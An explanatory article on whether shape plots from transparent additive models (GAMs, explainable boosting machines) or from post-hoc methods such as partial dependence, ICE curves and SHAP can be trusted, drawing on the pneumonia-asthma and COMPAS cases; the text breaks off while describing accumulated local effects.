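# Explaining black-box models or building transparent ones: whether shape plots can be trusted

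## What a shape plot shows

A shape plot is a curve showing how a predictive model's output varies with one of its inputs. For example, it might show the estimated risk of dying from pneumonia for patients aged 18 to 106. Hospitals, lenders and courts use statistical models to estimate such risks, and the people who build or check those models draw shape plots to see what a model does with each input. Some models compute their predictions from such curves. Others contain no curves, so software has to reconstruct them by feeding the finished model many inputs and recording the outputs. Researchers disagree about how far to trust either kind of plot, and about whether anyone should rely on a model without built-in curves when the stakes are high.

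### Models, features and black boxes

The models in this dispute mostly work on tabular data, which *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) compares to a spreadsheet, with one observation per row and one variable per column. The pneumonia data that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) analysed in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* has 14,199 rows, one per patient, and 46 columns, called features, such as age, heart rate and history of asthma. A further column records the outcome, which was death for 1,542 patients (10.86%).

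Training searches for a function that takes the feature values in a row and returns a number close to the outcome. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and set aside another 4,352 to test the result. Once training stops, the function is fixed. This fixed function is the model, and it always gives the same risk for the same 46 values. A shape plot shows the function, so it describes patients only indirectly.

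Some of these functions are simple enough to check by hand. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Boosting instead combines decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features. It adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that the earlier ones left, and nobody can hold a thousand of them in mind. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, would therefore be a black box to a defendant even if its secret formula were short.

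A transparent model is one whose form lets a person see how it makes each prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a usable test of transparency, which is how far a human can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure alone. Transparency comes in degrees, and Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the variables relate jointly to models with one light constraint, such as an output that must rise whenever a certain feature rises. Even a simple form, such as a linear model, becomes hard to read once it has many features and many terms that combine them, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*.

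### Adding up a risk

The transparent models at the centre of the argument are generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM has one function for each feature, and it makes a prediction by adding their values to a baseline:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a shape function, and its graph is that feature's shape plot. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explains why additivity is the property that matters: each value depends on a single feature, and the model only adds the values, so each value counts as that feature's contribution. The formula doesn't specify how to find the functions. Some algorithms fit smooth curves, while explainable boosting machines build the functions from many small trees. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) show plots of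 the same feature that range from smooth lines to staircases.

The vertical axis of most medical shape plots shows log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Contributions are added as log-odds because adding probabilities can give impossible totals, such as 120% from three contributions of 40%. Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, and zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a log-odds total s back to a probability.

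Take an invented patient in a model with a baseline of −2, whose age contributes 1.0 and whose blood pressure contributes 0.5.

| Term | Contribution | Running total (log-odds) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Age | +1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Blood pressure | +0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

The order of the rows doesn't affect the final risk of 38%, but it does change the size of the steps in percentage points. Age raises the risk by 15 points if it is added first, and by 20 points, from 18% to 38%, if it is added after blood pressure. In both cases age adds exactly 1.0 to the log-odds, and adding 1.0 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The heights on a shape plot therefore can't be read as percentage points.

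A reader can find a feature's contribution for a patient by locating the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reading the height of the curve at that point. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50, then rises, slowly at first, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. With a baseline of about −2.2 (a 10% risk) and every other contribution at zero, a 40-year-old patient would have a risk of roughly 8% and an 86-year-old roughly 14%.

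Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and they add the amount they subtract to the baseline. A curve therefore crosses zero where the feature's contribution equals its average. Age 70 contributes nothing relative to the average pneumonia patient in the data, but most of those patients were between 60 and 90, so being 70 may still be harmful.

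### One prediction or the whole model

The curve can be read both locally and globally. Its height at one patient's age is part of a local explanation, which accounts for a single prediction. The entire curve is global because it shows how the model treats age for everybody. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes this distinction for a linear model, the simplest case, where the weight on a feature is global and the weight multiplied by one person's value is local.

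The larger a model is, the longer its global description. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to go through. So they explained predictions for individual patients instead, ranking the terms by how much each added to that patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the top terms were 40 inpatient visits overall (+0.31), 19 in the past year (+0.30), 10 in the past six months (+0.28) and 4 in the past three (+0.21), followed by large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. These six terms add up to about 1.5, but moving from the baseline to 93% takes a total of nearly 5. The short list therefore left out more than two thirds of the sum, even though the model was transparent.

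Black-box models need separate tools for the two levels. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects produce global curves. SHAP assigns each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction, and an analyst can plot a feature's numbers for many records against its values.

### Interaction and correlation

Two words in this debate sound alike and mean different things. A function has an interaction between two features, in the definition that Friedman and Popescu (2008) use in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, if the difference that a change in one feature makes to the output depends on the value of the other. A GAM with only single-feature functions cannot contain one on its own scale. Going from 50 to 86 adds 0.62 to the log-odds of every patient, whatever else is wrong with them. (On the probability scale the same model does interact, as the 15 and 20 points above show.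 Additivity is always relative to a scale.)

Caruana and colleagues also included two-feature functions in their pneumonia model, using cross-validation to select 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One pair was age and cancer. Risk rose with age, as expected, in patients without cancer, but in patients with cancer it was highest in the youngest and lower in those who had developed the disease later in life. A single age curve cannot show both patterns, so a two-feature function needs a heat map with one feature on each axis.

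Correlation is a relation between features in the data, and it exists before anyone trains a model. The readmission patient's visit counts are an example. Every visit in the past three months is also a visit in the past six months and the past year, so the columns rise and fall together, but a model may still add up their contributions with no interaction. People often use "correlated" for any sort of dependence, which is risky because the usual correlation coefficient measures only straight-line association. Molnar and colleagues show two features that depend heavily on each other while the coefficient stays close to zero.

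*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) uses house prices to illustrate both interaction and dependence. Longitude and latitude interact, predicting little separately but a great deal together, because it takes both to fix a location. Closeness to the ocean depends on the coordinates, so it is informative by itself but unnecessary in a model that already has them.

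König and colleagues also give a formula in which interaction and correlation can be set independently. Let the outcome be Y = X₁ + X₂ + c·X₁·X₂, where c sets the interaction and both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation β. In their first setting, c and β are both zero, each feature alone accounts for half of the variance of Y, and the two together account for all of it. In their second, c = √6 and β = 0.5, and the figures are the same because the interaction makes the features more informative together, the correlation makes them partly redundant, and the two effects cancel. Somebody who knew only how well each set of features predicts Y could not tell whether both relations were present or neither was.

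Strong correlation between features also blurs the difference between a one-feature curve and an interaction inside a fitted model. If X₂ nearly equals X₁, then the product X₁·X₂ nearly equals X₁ squared, which is a curve in one feature. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) reports this substitution in its simulations. Reordering the features so that the interacting pair was less correlated made the substitution less effective. Conversely, Friedman and Popescu warn that an accurate model may express a one-feature curve as an interaction with a highly correlated feature, creating a "spurious" interaction that the real relationship lacks.

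### Three questions about trust

Someone who asks whether to trust a shape plot may be asking whether it shows what the model computes, whether another, equally good model would give the same plot, or whether the pattern is true of the world. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

A plot is faithful to a model if it correctly shows what the model computes. GAM plots are faithful by construction. The *Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models*, which deals with GAMs whose shape functions are small neural networks, claims that the plots show exactly how the model makes its predictions, and this is correct for an additive model. When software computes a curve from a black box, it reduces a function of dozens of features to one line. Whether that line is faithful depends on the method and on what the reader takes the line to mean.

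Faithful plots can still contradict one another. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of GAM on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending. Three of the models had similar accuracy, but race had almost no effect on the prediction in one and a strong effect in another. Each plot showed its own model correctly, so inspecting any one of them more closely would not have settled which to believe.

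Molnar and colleagues generated 20 features of pure noise and an outcome unrelated to any of them, then fitted boosted trees to a small sample. SHAP values showed that the model used all the features. Shuffling a feature's values in fresh data did not make the predictions worse, because no feature carried any information about the outcome. Both results were accurate, but the first described the model and the second described the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), a paper on Shapley values, argues that the choice between the two depends on the application. A different choice worked better in each of its two examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

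Real data has the same problem, though less neatly. The pneumonia model's heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, but Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range; staff had apparently coded all normal rates as zero. That part of the curve accurately shows what the model does, but no patient data supports it. A pattern can also be real and still mislead. In the intensive-care data of the *Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models*, patients with AIDS have a lower predicted risk of death. The researchers consulted doctors, who thought this was probably right, because a patient admitted for AIDS was not admitted for something more dangerous. The association would presumably hold for new patients in the same hospital, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the feature. The question about the world is therefore two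 questions, one about prediction and one about cause.

Researchers take three positions on these questions. Rudin and others who favour transparent models argue that high-stakes decisions should be made with models whose plots are the model itself. Others would use the most accurate model available, black box or not, and explain it after training with curves and attributions. A third group sees both kinds of plot as summaries of a function, each with known limits, and thinks the choice between them depends on what the reader wants to find out.

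## The case for models that are transparent from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research both argue that people should base high-stakes decisions on transparent models. Rudin reasons mostly about what an explanation can be, while Caruana draws on a hospital project in which acting on a true pattern in the data could have killed patients.

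### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

According to Rudin, an explanation of a black box usually means a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour in a form people can read. Many researchers call this model a surrogate.

1. Suppose the surrogate gave the same output as the black box for every possible input. The two would then be the same function, and since people can read the surrogate, nobody would need the black box.
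2. A surrogate that is simpler than the black box must therefore differ from it for some inputs.
3. The user doesn't know which inputs those are. A measured agreement of 90% doesn't tell a defendant whether their own case falls in the other 10%.
4. A user who can't tell the right explanations from the wrong ones has no grounds to trust any particular explanation, or to trust the black box because of it.
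5. An equally accurate transparent model avoids the problem, so people should use one when the stakes are high.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because anyone who can query the black box can run both models on the case in question and check whether the outputs match. But matching outputs don't show that the two models reached them in the same way, and that problem matters more than the 10%.

Rao (2025) turns the first two steps into a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Two functions that agree on every input have the same shortest program, so an explanation less complex than the model must disagree with it on some input. The theorem doesn't establish how often they disagree or by how much. Rao also shows that an explanation can be accurate in one region of the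 inputs and much simpler than an explanation of the whole model.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every model that looks complicated. If a model consists of a thousand small trees that each use a single feature, the trees add up to one table per feature, and those tables describe the model briefly and exactly. By Rudin's reasoning, such a model was always interpretable, even though its trees looked unreadable.

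The argument also applies to shape plots. Adding up one curve per feature gives a GAM, so curves computed from a black box can reproduce its predictions for every input only if the black box itself computes a GAM.

Step 5 requires an equally accurate transparent model to be available. Benchmarks can partly settle whether one is, but *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect one. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so a large collection of good models probably contains a simple one. Reoffending and illness are noisy in this sense, because two people with identical records can have different outcomes. The argument has much less force for recognising objects in photographs, which isn't noisy in this sense because a picture of a chair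 always contains a chair. Even for noisy problems, the argument gives a reason to expect a good simple model but no method for finding it.

Rudin also thinks comparisons on a fixed dataset miss part of the benefit of transparent models. She worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data and redefine the problem. Those revisions improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

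### The race of a surrogate

Rudin's best-known example of a misleading surrogate concerns COMPAS, a secret risk score used by courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race had an effect in this model even with age and criminal history included, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

The conclusion doesn't follow, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a black box flags people based only on whether they have more than three prior arrests. In one racial group, 80 out of 100 people have more than three, and in another, 20 out of 100 do. A surrogate that flags everyone in the first group and nobody in the second matches the black box on 160 of the 200 people, or 80%, even though the surrogate uses only race and the black box doesn't use race at all.

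ProPublica's model was better than this because it also included age and criminal history. But it was linear, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If risk falls steeply with age among the young and then levels off, a straight line leaves errors at both ends. If the racial groups differ in age, the race term can absorb some of those errors. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history.

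This does not fully clear COMPAS. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, still call its dependence on race unclear, because nobody outside the company can inspect the model. A score that ignores race can also still be higher on average for one group. The example does show that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model reached them, and running both models on a defendant's case would not reveal the error. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

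Rudin also objects that the COMPAS score doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The calculation also needs more than 130 items. If a clerk mistyped 1% of them at random, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error. Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of COMPAS, and a defendant could check its prediction in a few seconds.

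### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Yet the researchers decided the networks were too dangerous to use on patients.

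One of the competing methods produced if-then rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues explain that the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than of other patients. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds that they may also have arrived earlier in the illness, since people with asthma often seek care sooner. But the hospitals wanted to use a model to decide whom to admit, and this one would have recommended sending asthmatics home because their death rate was low, when it was low because of intensive care.

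The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could repair it in several ways, such as retraining without the asthmatics or deleting the asthma column. They were more worried about patterns that no rule had exposed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The project therefore went ahead with logistic regression, which had also given asthma a negative weight, but one that the researchers could find and change.

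Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets. The asthma plot has only two values, one for patients without asthma and a lower risk for those with it. A doctor can see at a glance that this is backwards for deciding whom to admit. The plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, neither of which the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, and would edit both curves if an investigation confirmed it. Another curve showed lower risk for patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

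Editing means changing a curve in the finished model. An expert can set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In an invented example, a patient has a baseline log-odds of −2.2, an asthma contribution of −0.3 and no other contributions, so the model predicts a risk of about 8%. Setting the curve to zero changes the prediction to 10%, and redrawing it so that asthma contributes +0.5 changes it to 15%. Predictions for otherwise identical patients without asthma can stay the same. Because each curve averages zero over the training patients, deleting one leaves the average log-odds unchanged.

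Caruana insists that a suspect feature must stay in the model during training. If an analyst deletes the asthma column first, correlated features such as wheezing can take over part of its effect, and there is no asthma plot in which to spot the problem. The reference manual *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* gives similar advice for InterpretML, Microsoft's open-source package for these models. It describes functions that rescale a curve, remove it, or force it to only rise or only fall. It recommends forcing the direction after training, because a constraint during training may lead the algorithm to compensate through a correlated feature and hide the problem.

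The +0.5 has to come from a doctor's judgement, because the pneumonia data can't show how asthmatics would fare without intensive care. They usually received it, and withholding it to find out would be unethical. Editing that one curve also leaves in place any part of the pattern captured by the lung-disease curve. Whether the curve needs editing at all depends on what the model is for. Caruana considers the unedited model good for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients will fare under the care they actually get.

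The case is strong evidence that somebody should look for such patterns, but weaker evidence that only a transparent model can reveal them. A curve computed from the neural network might have shown the asthma effect too. Similarly, Rudin describes a network that read X-rays by relying partly on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine, and concedes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

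### Training an explainable boosting machine

The additive models discussed here are the forerunners of the explainable boosting machine (EBM). In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) compared ways of fitting shape functions and found that boosting small trees and averaging over resampled data worked best. Lou and Caruana then worked with others on adding pairs of features. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first software under the EBM name.

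Training starts with every curve flat at zero. The algorithm computes the residuals, which for a numerical outcome are the gaps between the recorded outcomes and the current predictions. It then fits a very small tree to these residuals using only the first feature. In the current default settings the tree has two leaves, so it makes a single cut. If that feature is age, the cut might separate patients under 67 from those of 67 or over. If the older patients' outcomes are on average 0.5 higher than predicted, the algorithm multiplies 0.5 by a learning rate, 0.04 by default, and adds the result, 0.02, to that part of the age curve. Then it recomputes the residuals and does the same for the second feature, and so on through all the features. It repeats this cycle until predictions for records held back from training no longer improve.

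InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a guide to the algorithm, explains that the low learning rate keeps the order of the features from mattering much. Suppose a dataset contains the same column twice, and one cut captures its whole effect. With a learning rate of 1, the first copy would take the entire effect and the second would get nothing. With a rate of 0.04, the first copy takes 4% of the effect, the second takes 4% of what is left, and after many rounds they have about 51% and 49% of it.

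The algorithm repeats the whole procedure on different random subsets of the records and averages the resulting curves, a method called bagging. The default is 16 repetitions, while Caruana and colleagues used 100 for pneumonia. Averaging reduces the effect of chance patterns in any one subset, and the spread between repetitions provides the error bars on the plot. For example, the pneumonia curve jumps at age 86, but the error bars there are wide, so Caruana and colleagues leave open whether the jump is real.

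The algorithm handles pairs of features last. According to Caruana (2020), it freezes the single-feature curves and computes what they fail to predict. A quick method called FAST then ranks all possible pairs by how well they match this remainder. The user decides how many pairs to keep, and the algorithm boosts those in rotation as before. Each tree at this stage makes one cut on one feature of the pair and two on the other, according to SelfExplainML's *Explainable Boosting Machines*, the guide to another software package.

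Strict rotation has not been InterpretML's default for training EBMs since February 2024, though descriptions of EBMs usually cover only that method. The software now begins with rounds that smooth the curves and mixes in "greedy" steps, which favour the features expected to improve the model most. According to InterpretML, these changes can improve accuracy and may also change the curves, so two analysts using different versions of the software on the same data can get different plots.

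### Why the plots are exact

An EBM may contain many thousands of trees, but each tree in the first stage uses only one feature, so all the trees for age can be added up into a single table that lists the contribution for each age. The age plot is a graph of that table. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number in each table and adds the numbers together, which a person could do with the plots and a calculator.

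For a model with only single-feature curves, a short calculation shows that the plot leaves nothing out. Take two people who are identical except that one is 50 and the other 86, and subtract one log-odds from the other. The baseline and all the other contributions cancel:

f(86, everything else) − f(50, everything else) = f_age(86) − f_age(50)

The answer is the same whatever values the other features take. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) uses this subtraction to extract the curves from any such model, whatever algorithm produced it. In a black box, the difference generally changes with the other features, so there is no single age curve to extract.

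If the model also has a pairwise term, such as a heat map for age and cancer, going from age 50 to 86 can change the contributions of both the age curve and the heat map, so the curve alone no longer gives the whole effect of age. The split between the two isn't unique either, because subtracting 0.2 from the age curve above 70 and adding 0.2 to the heat map above 70 leaves every prediction unchanged. Chang and colleagues use a convention called purification, which moves as much as possible into the single-feature curves. The full set of plots still describes the model exactly, but the shape of any one curve depends partly on the convention.

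Other models share this property with EBMs. Since the 1980s, statisticians have fitted GAMs with splines, smooth curves joined from simple pieces. Caruana and colleagues found that splines missed details in the pneumonia data, such as how risk varies within the normal range of body temperature. Neural GAMs include neural additive models and NODE-GAM, which builds a neural network out of trees and restricts its connections so that each tree depends on one feature. Their plots are exact for the same reason an EBM's are, although the curves can differ considerably.

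### Reasons, appeals and trade secrets

Recent defences of transparent models give more weight to the person affected by the decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that people can contest a decision only if they can examine the reasoning behind it and identify the point they disagree with. Leonelli names two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, the second of which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near one case. Anyone who challenges an explanation from either method is challenging an approximation of the black box's reasoning.

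Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who earns 42,000 a year. If the lender uses a GAM and its income curve dips between 40,000 and 45,000, the applicant can point to the dip and ask the lender to justify it. If the applicant has only an attribution that gives income a large negative share, the lender can reply that the number reflects how the explanation method works. Leonelli goes too far in saying that attribution methods have no formal relationship to the model, since software calculates SHAP values from the model's outputs by a fixed formula. Even so, showing that an attribution is unreasonable doesn't show that any step in the model is unreasonable.

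Leonelli doesn't recommend GAMs, however. The systems at issue are large language models, and "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with stated probabilities, for the reasoning. Rudin's advice assumes that the builder can still choose a transparent model for the task.

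*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that a developer can deliberately train a model so that post-hoc methods fail to capture its real logic. Regulators who see only the explanation would have little protection against such deception.

The Reserve Bank of India already requires lenders to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this rule alongside Rudin's view that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims to need a black box, and adds that a regulator should test the claim that transparent models are as accurate, not assume it. Rudin has suggested forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She has also suggested a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing black boxes to report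 how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least force them to try those methods.

Companies have a commercial reason to resist transparent models, because nobody can charge much for three rules that fit on a card. Rudin admits that she sees no way round this except policy. Exact explanations also make a model easier to copy, according to *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), and a lender might keep a black box for that reason alone. The paper proposes models that give each customer a completely faithful reason but prevent outsiders from reconstructing the whole model from a few queries. An applicant could then contest their own rejection, but a journalist could not check the complete set of curves.

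### Transparent models that nobody can follow

The main reply to Rudin and Caruana is that an exact plot helps only if somebody looks at it, and a transparent model can have too many plots for anyone to check. At a minute each, reviewing the 4,456 terms of the hospital readmission model would take more than 74 hours. Even with InterpretML's default settings, a regression model with 200 features has 200 curves and 180 heat maps, because the software adds feature pairs equal to 90% of the number of features.

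Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms of a large model by importance, and a few terms usually account for most of the effect. For a single patient, fewer than 100 of the readmission model's terms typically matter. But a dangerous pattern may not rank high. If a condition affects one patient in a thousand, removing its curve barely changes the AUC, even if the curve would cause all those patients to be sent home. Sorting by the largest contribution a term can make for any patient would catch the pattern. Caruana and colleagues list that measure too, but don't claim that any single ranking is best.

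A large GAM still has an advantage over a black box here. A doctor who is worried about asthma can open the asthma plot and see exactly what asthma adds to the model's prediction, apart from any pairwise terms that include it. Patterns that nobody thought to worry about remain a problem, and the pneumonia researchers rejected the neural networks because of such patterns.

There is also evidence that explanations of a black box can convey about as much as a GAM does. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into additive predictors and measures how well these predict the outcome. On its datasets, the predictor built from SHAP came very close to the GAM. The paper acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons, and that a high score doesn't show that a person could understand the explanation. The second limitation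 also applies to a GAM with 380 plots.

Rudin's standard is stricter than Caruana's. She cites the finding that people can handle only about five to nine things at once, and by that measure even the pneumonia model, with 56 terms, is too big to take in as a whole. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose entire calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and usually prefer the former. They list making GAMs sparser, with fewer terms, as an open problem. By 2025 Rudin was describing sparse GAMs small enough to fit on an index card.

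One way to get a small model is to charge for size during training. For rule lists and decision trees, Rudin minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules or leaves

With λ = 0.01, a further rule is included only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. Small effects, and effects on few people, are therefore the first to be left out. Rudin and colleagues concede that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, especially in extremely small models, but they deny that there is one between accuracy and interpretability in general. If people can follow only small models, that distinction is less reassuring than it seems, because step 5 of Rudin's argument then requires a small model to match the black box's accuracy. A GAM with hundreds of curves would no longer count.

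## The case for explaining an accurate model after training

Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, agree with Rudin that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They accept that an explanation of a complicated model only approximates it. But they think the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complicated for anyone to follow, and they would rather explain such a model imperfectly than give up its accuracy.

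### Choosing the model for its accuracy

An analyst who plans to explain a model after training can choose it purely for how well it predicts. Choosing a transparent model instead can mean less accurate predictions, as the 1990s pneumonia project shows. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the project's neural networks ranked the two in the wrong order about 14% of the time on one dataset, while logistic regression, the transparent option, did so about 23% of the time. A hospital that uses the weaker ranking to decide whom to admit will send home more patients who needed a bed.

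*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman's view that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". It adds that once people have given up interpretability for accuracy, any insight into what the model is doing helps.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, offer some evidence for Breiman's view. They used three medical datasets to predict the progression of chronic kidney disease, the length of hospital procedures, and deaths over twenty years among 14,407 Americans in a survey. Boosted trees were more accurate than linear models and neural networks on all three. The comparison didn't include a GAM, so it doesn't show that a transparent model of that kind would have done worse.

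The same researchers argue that a model can be easy to read and still give a false picture of the data. They kept the real survey records, with their 79 features, but replaced the deaths with an invented outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. Age always had a linear effect on the log-odds, while the effect of body mass index changed from a straight line to a U shape over 11 versions of the data. As the U became more pronounced, the linear model gave more weight to features that played no part in the outcome, because they helped it approximate the curve. The boosted trees used only age and body mass index in every version.

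This is a good argument against linear models, but not against GAMs. The invented outcome was additive on the log-odds scale, so a GAM could have represented it exactly, with one straight line and one U-shaped curve.

Defenders of post-hoc explanation also answer Rudin's argument about surrogates by pointing out that partial dependence and accumulated local effects don't need a second model. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, recommend measuring how much each feature matters using only the fitted model and its training records, without a surrogate. The value of a partial dependence curve at age 70 is an average of the black box's own outputs for a stated set of inputs. It is correct as an average, though it may not describe any individual patient well.

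Zhu and Apley also think an explanation can only be expected to describe the model at hand accurately. If bad data or careless training produced a poor model, a faithful explanation of it will mislead people about the world, but Zhu and Apley attribute that fault to the model.

### Partial dependence and ICE curves

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence (PD) in the same 2001 paper as gradient boosting, the kind of boosting Lundberg and colleagues used. To draw a PD curve for one feature, an analyst needs the trained model and a set of records, usually the training data.

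1. Choose a value v for the feature.
2. Give the feature that value in every record and leave all the other features as they are.
3. Run the model on the altered records and average its predictions.
4. Repeat for other values across the feature's range and join up the averages.

For n records, the formula is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, other features of record i)

where f is the model. A small example is enough to check every method in this section by hand. The model is

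f = 2·x1 + x1·x2

and the data consists of four records, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The two features could stand for two medical conditions, with 1 for a patient who has the condition. The first condition adds 2 to the prediction if the patient has only that one, and 3 if the patient has both. The second condition adds nothing unless the patient also has the first.

The PD curve for x1 rises from PD(0) = 0 to PD(1) = 2.5. Setting x1 to 0 in all four records makes every prediction 0, and setting it to 1 gives predictions of 2, 3, 2 and 3, which are averaged to get PD(1).

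Goldstein and colleagues proposed leaving out the averaging in step 3. The analyst then has one curve for each record, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, other features of record i)

In the example, the ICE curves rise by 2 for the two records with x2 = 0 and by 3 for the two with x2 = 1. PD is the average of the ICE curves at each value, so software that has computed the ICE curves can draw PD with almost no extra computation.

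ICE curves can also be used to test for interaction. Goldstein and colleagues write a model without interactions between the plotted feature and the rest as g(feature) + h(other features). Changing the feature then changes only g, so all the ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Curves that aren't parallel, like the ones rising by 2 and by 3, show that the feature interacts with at least one other feature. Shapes are hard to compare when hundreds of curves start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also draw centred ICE curves, which subtract each curve's value at a common starting point. Another version plots the slope of each curve. If there is no interaction, all the slope curves coincide.

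The same decomposition shows what PD guarantees. If the model is g(feature) + h(other features), then PD(v) is g(v) plus a constant, the average of h, so PD recovers the correct curve apart from its height. If the model multiplies g and h instead, PD still recovers the correct shape as long as h doesn't average zero. In the example, 2·x1 + x1·x2 equals x1·(2 + x2), and 2 + x2 averages 2.5 over the four records, so PD is 2.5·x1.

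For other models, PD is guaranteed only to be the average prediction over the altered records. According to Goldstein and colleagues, Friedman himself described it as a useful summary when the feature doesn't depend too strongly on the others. An average can hide ICE curves that move in opposite directions, and step 2 can create records that couldn't exist, such as a pregnant 90-year-old.

Researchers have still found the averages useful. Goldstein and colleagues mention studies that used PD to understand a voter mobilisation experiment and to see how environmental conditions affect where a species of freshwater eel lives. In such work the pattern matters more than the prediction, and scientists might have missed the pattern if they had had to start with a readable model.

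### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016; published with Jingyu Zhu in 2020), mainly to avoid the unrealistic records that partial dependence (PD) creates. ALE moves each record only a short distance.

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, with about the same number of records in each.
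2. For every record in an interval, run the model twice, once with the feature at the interval's upper edge and once with it at the lower edge, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the point of interest.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

As a formula, before the constant is subtracted,

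ALE(v) = Σₖ average over records in interval k of [f(upper edge, others) − f(lower edge, others)]

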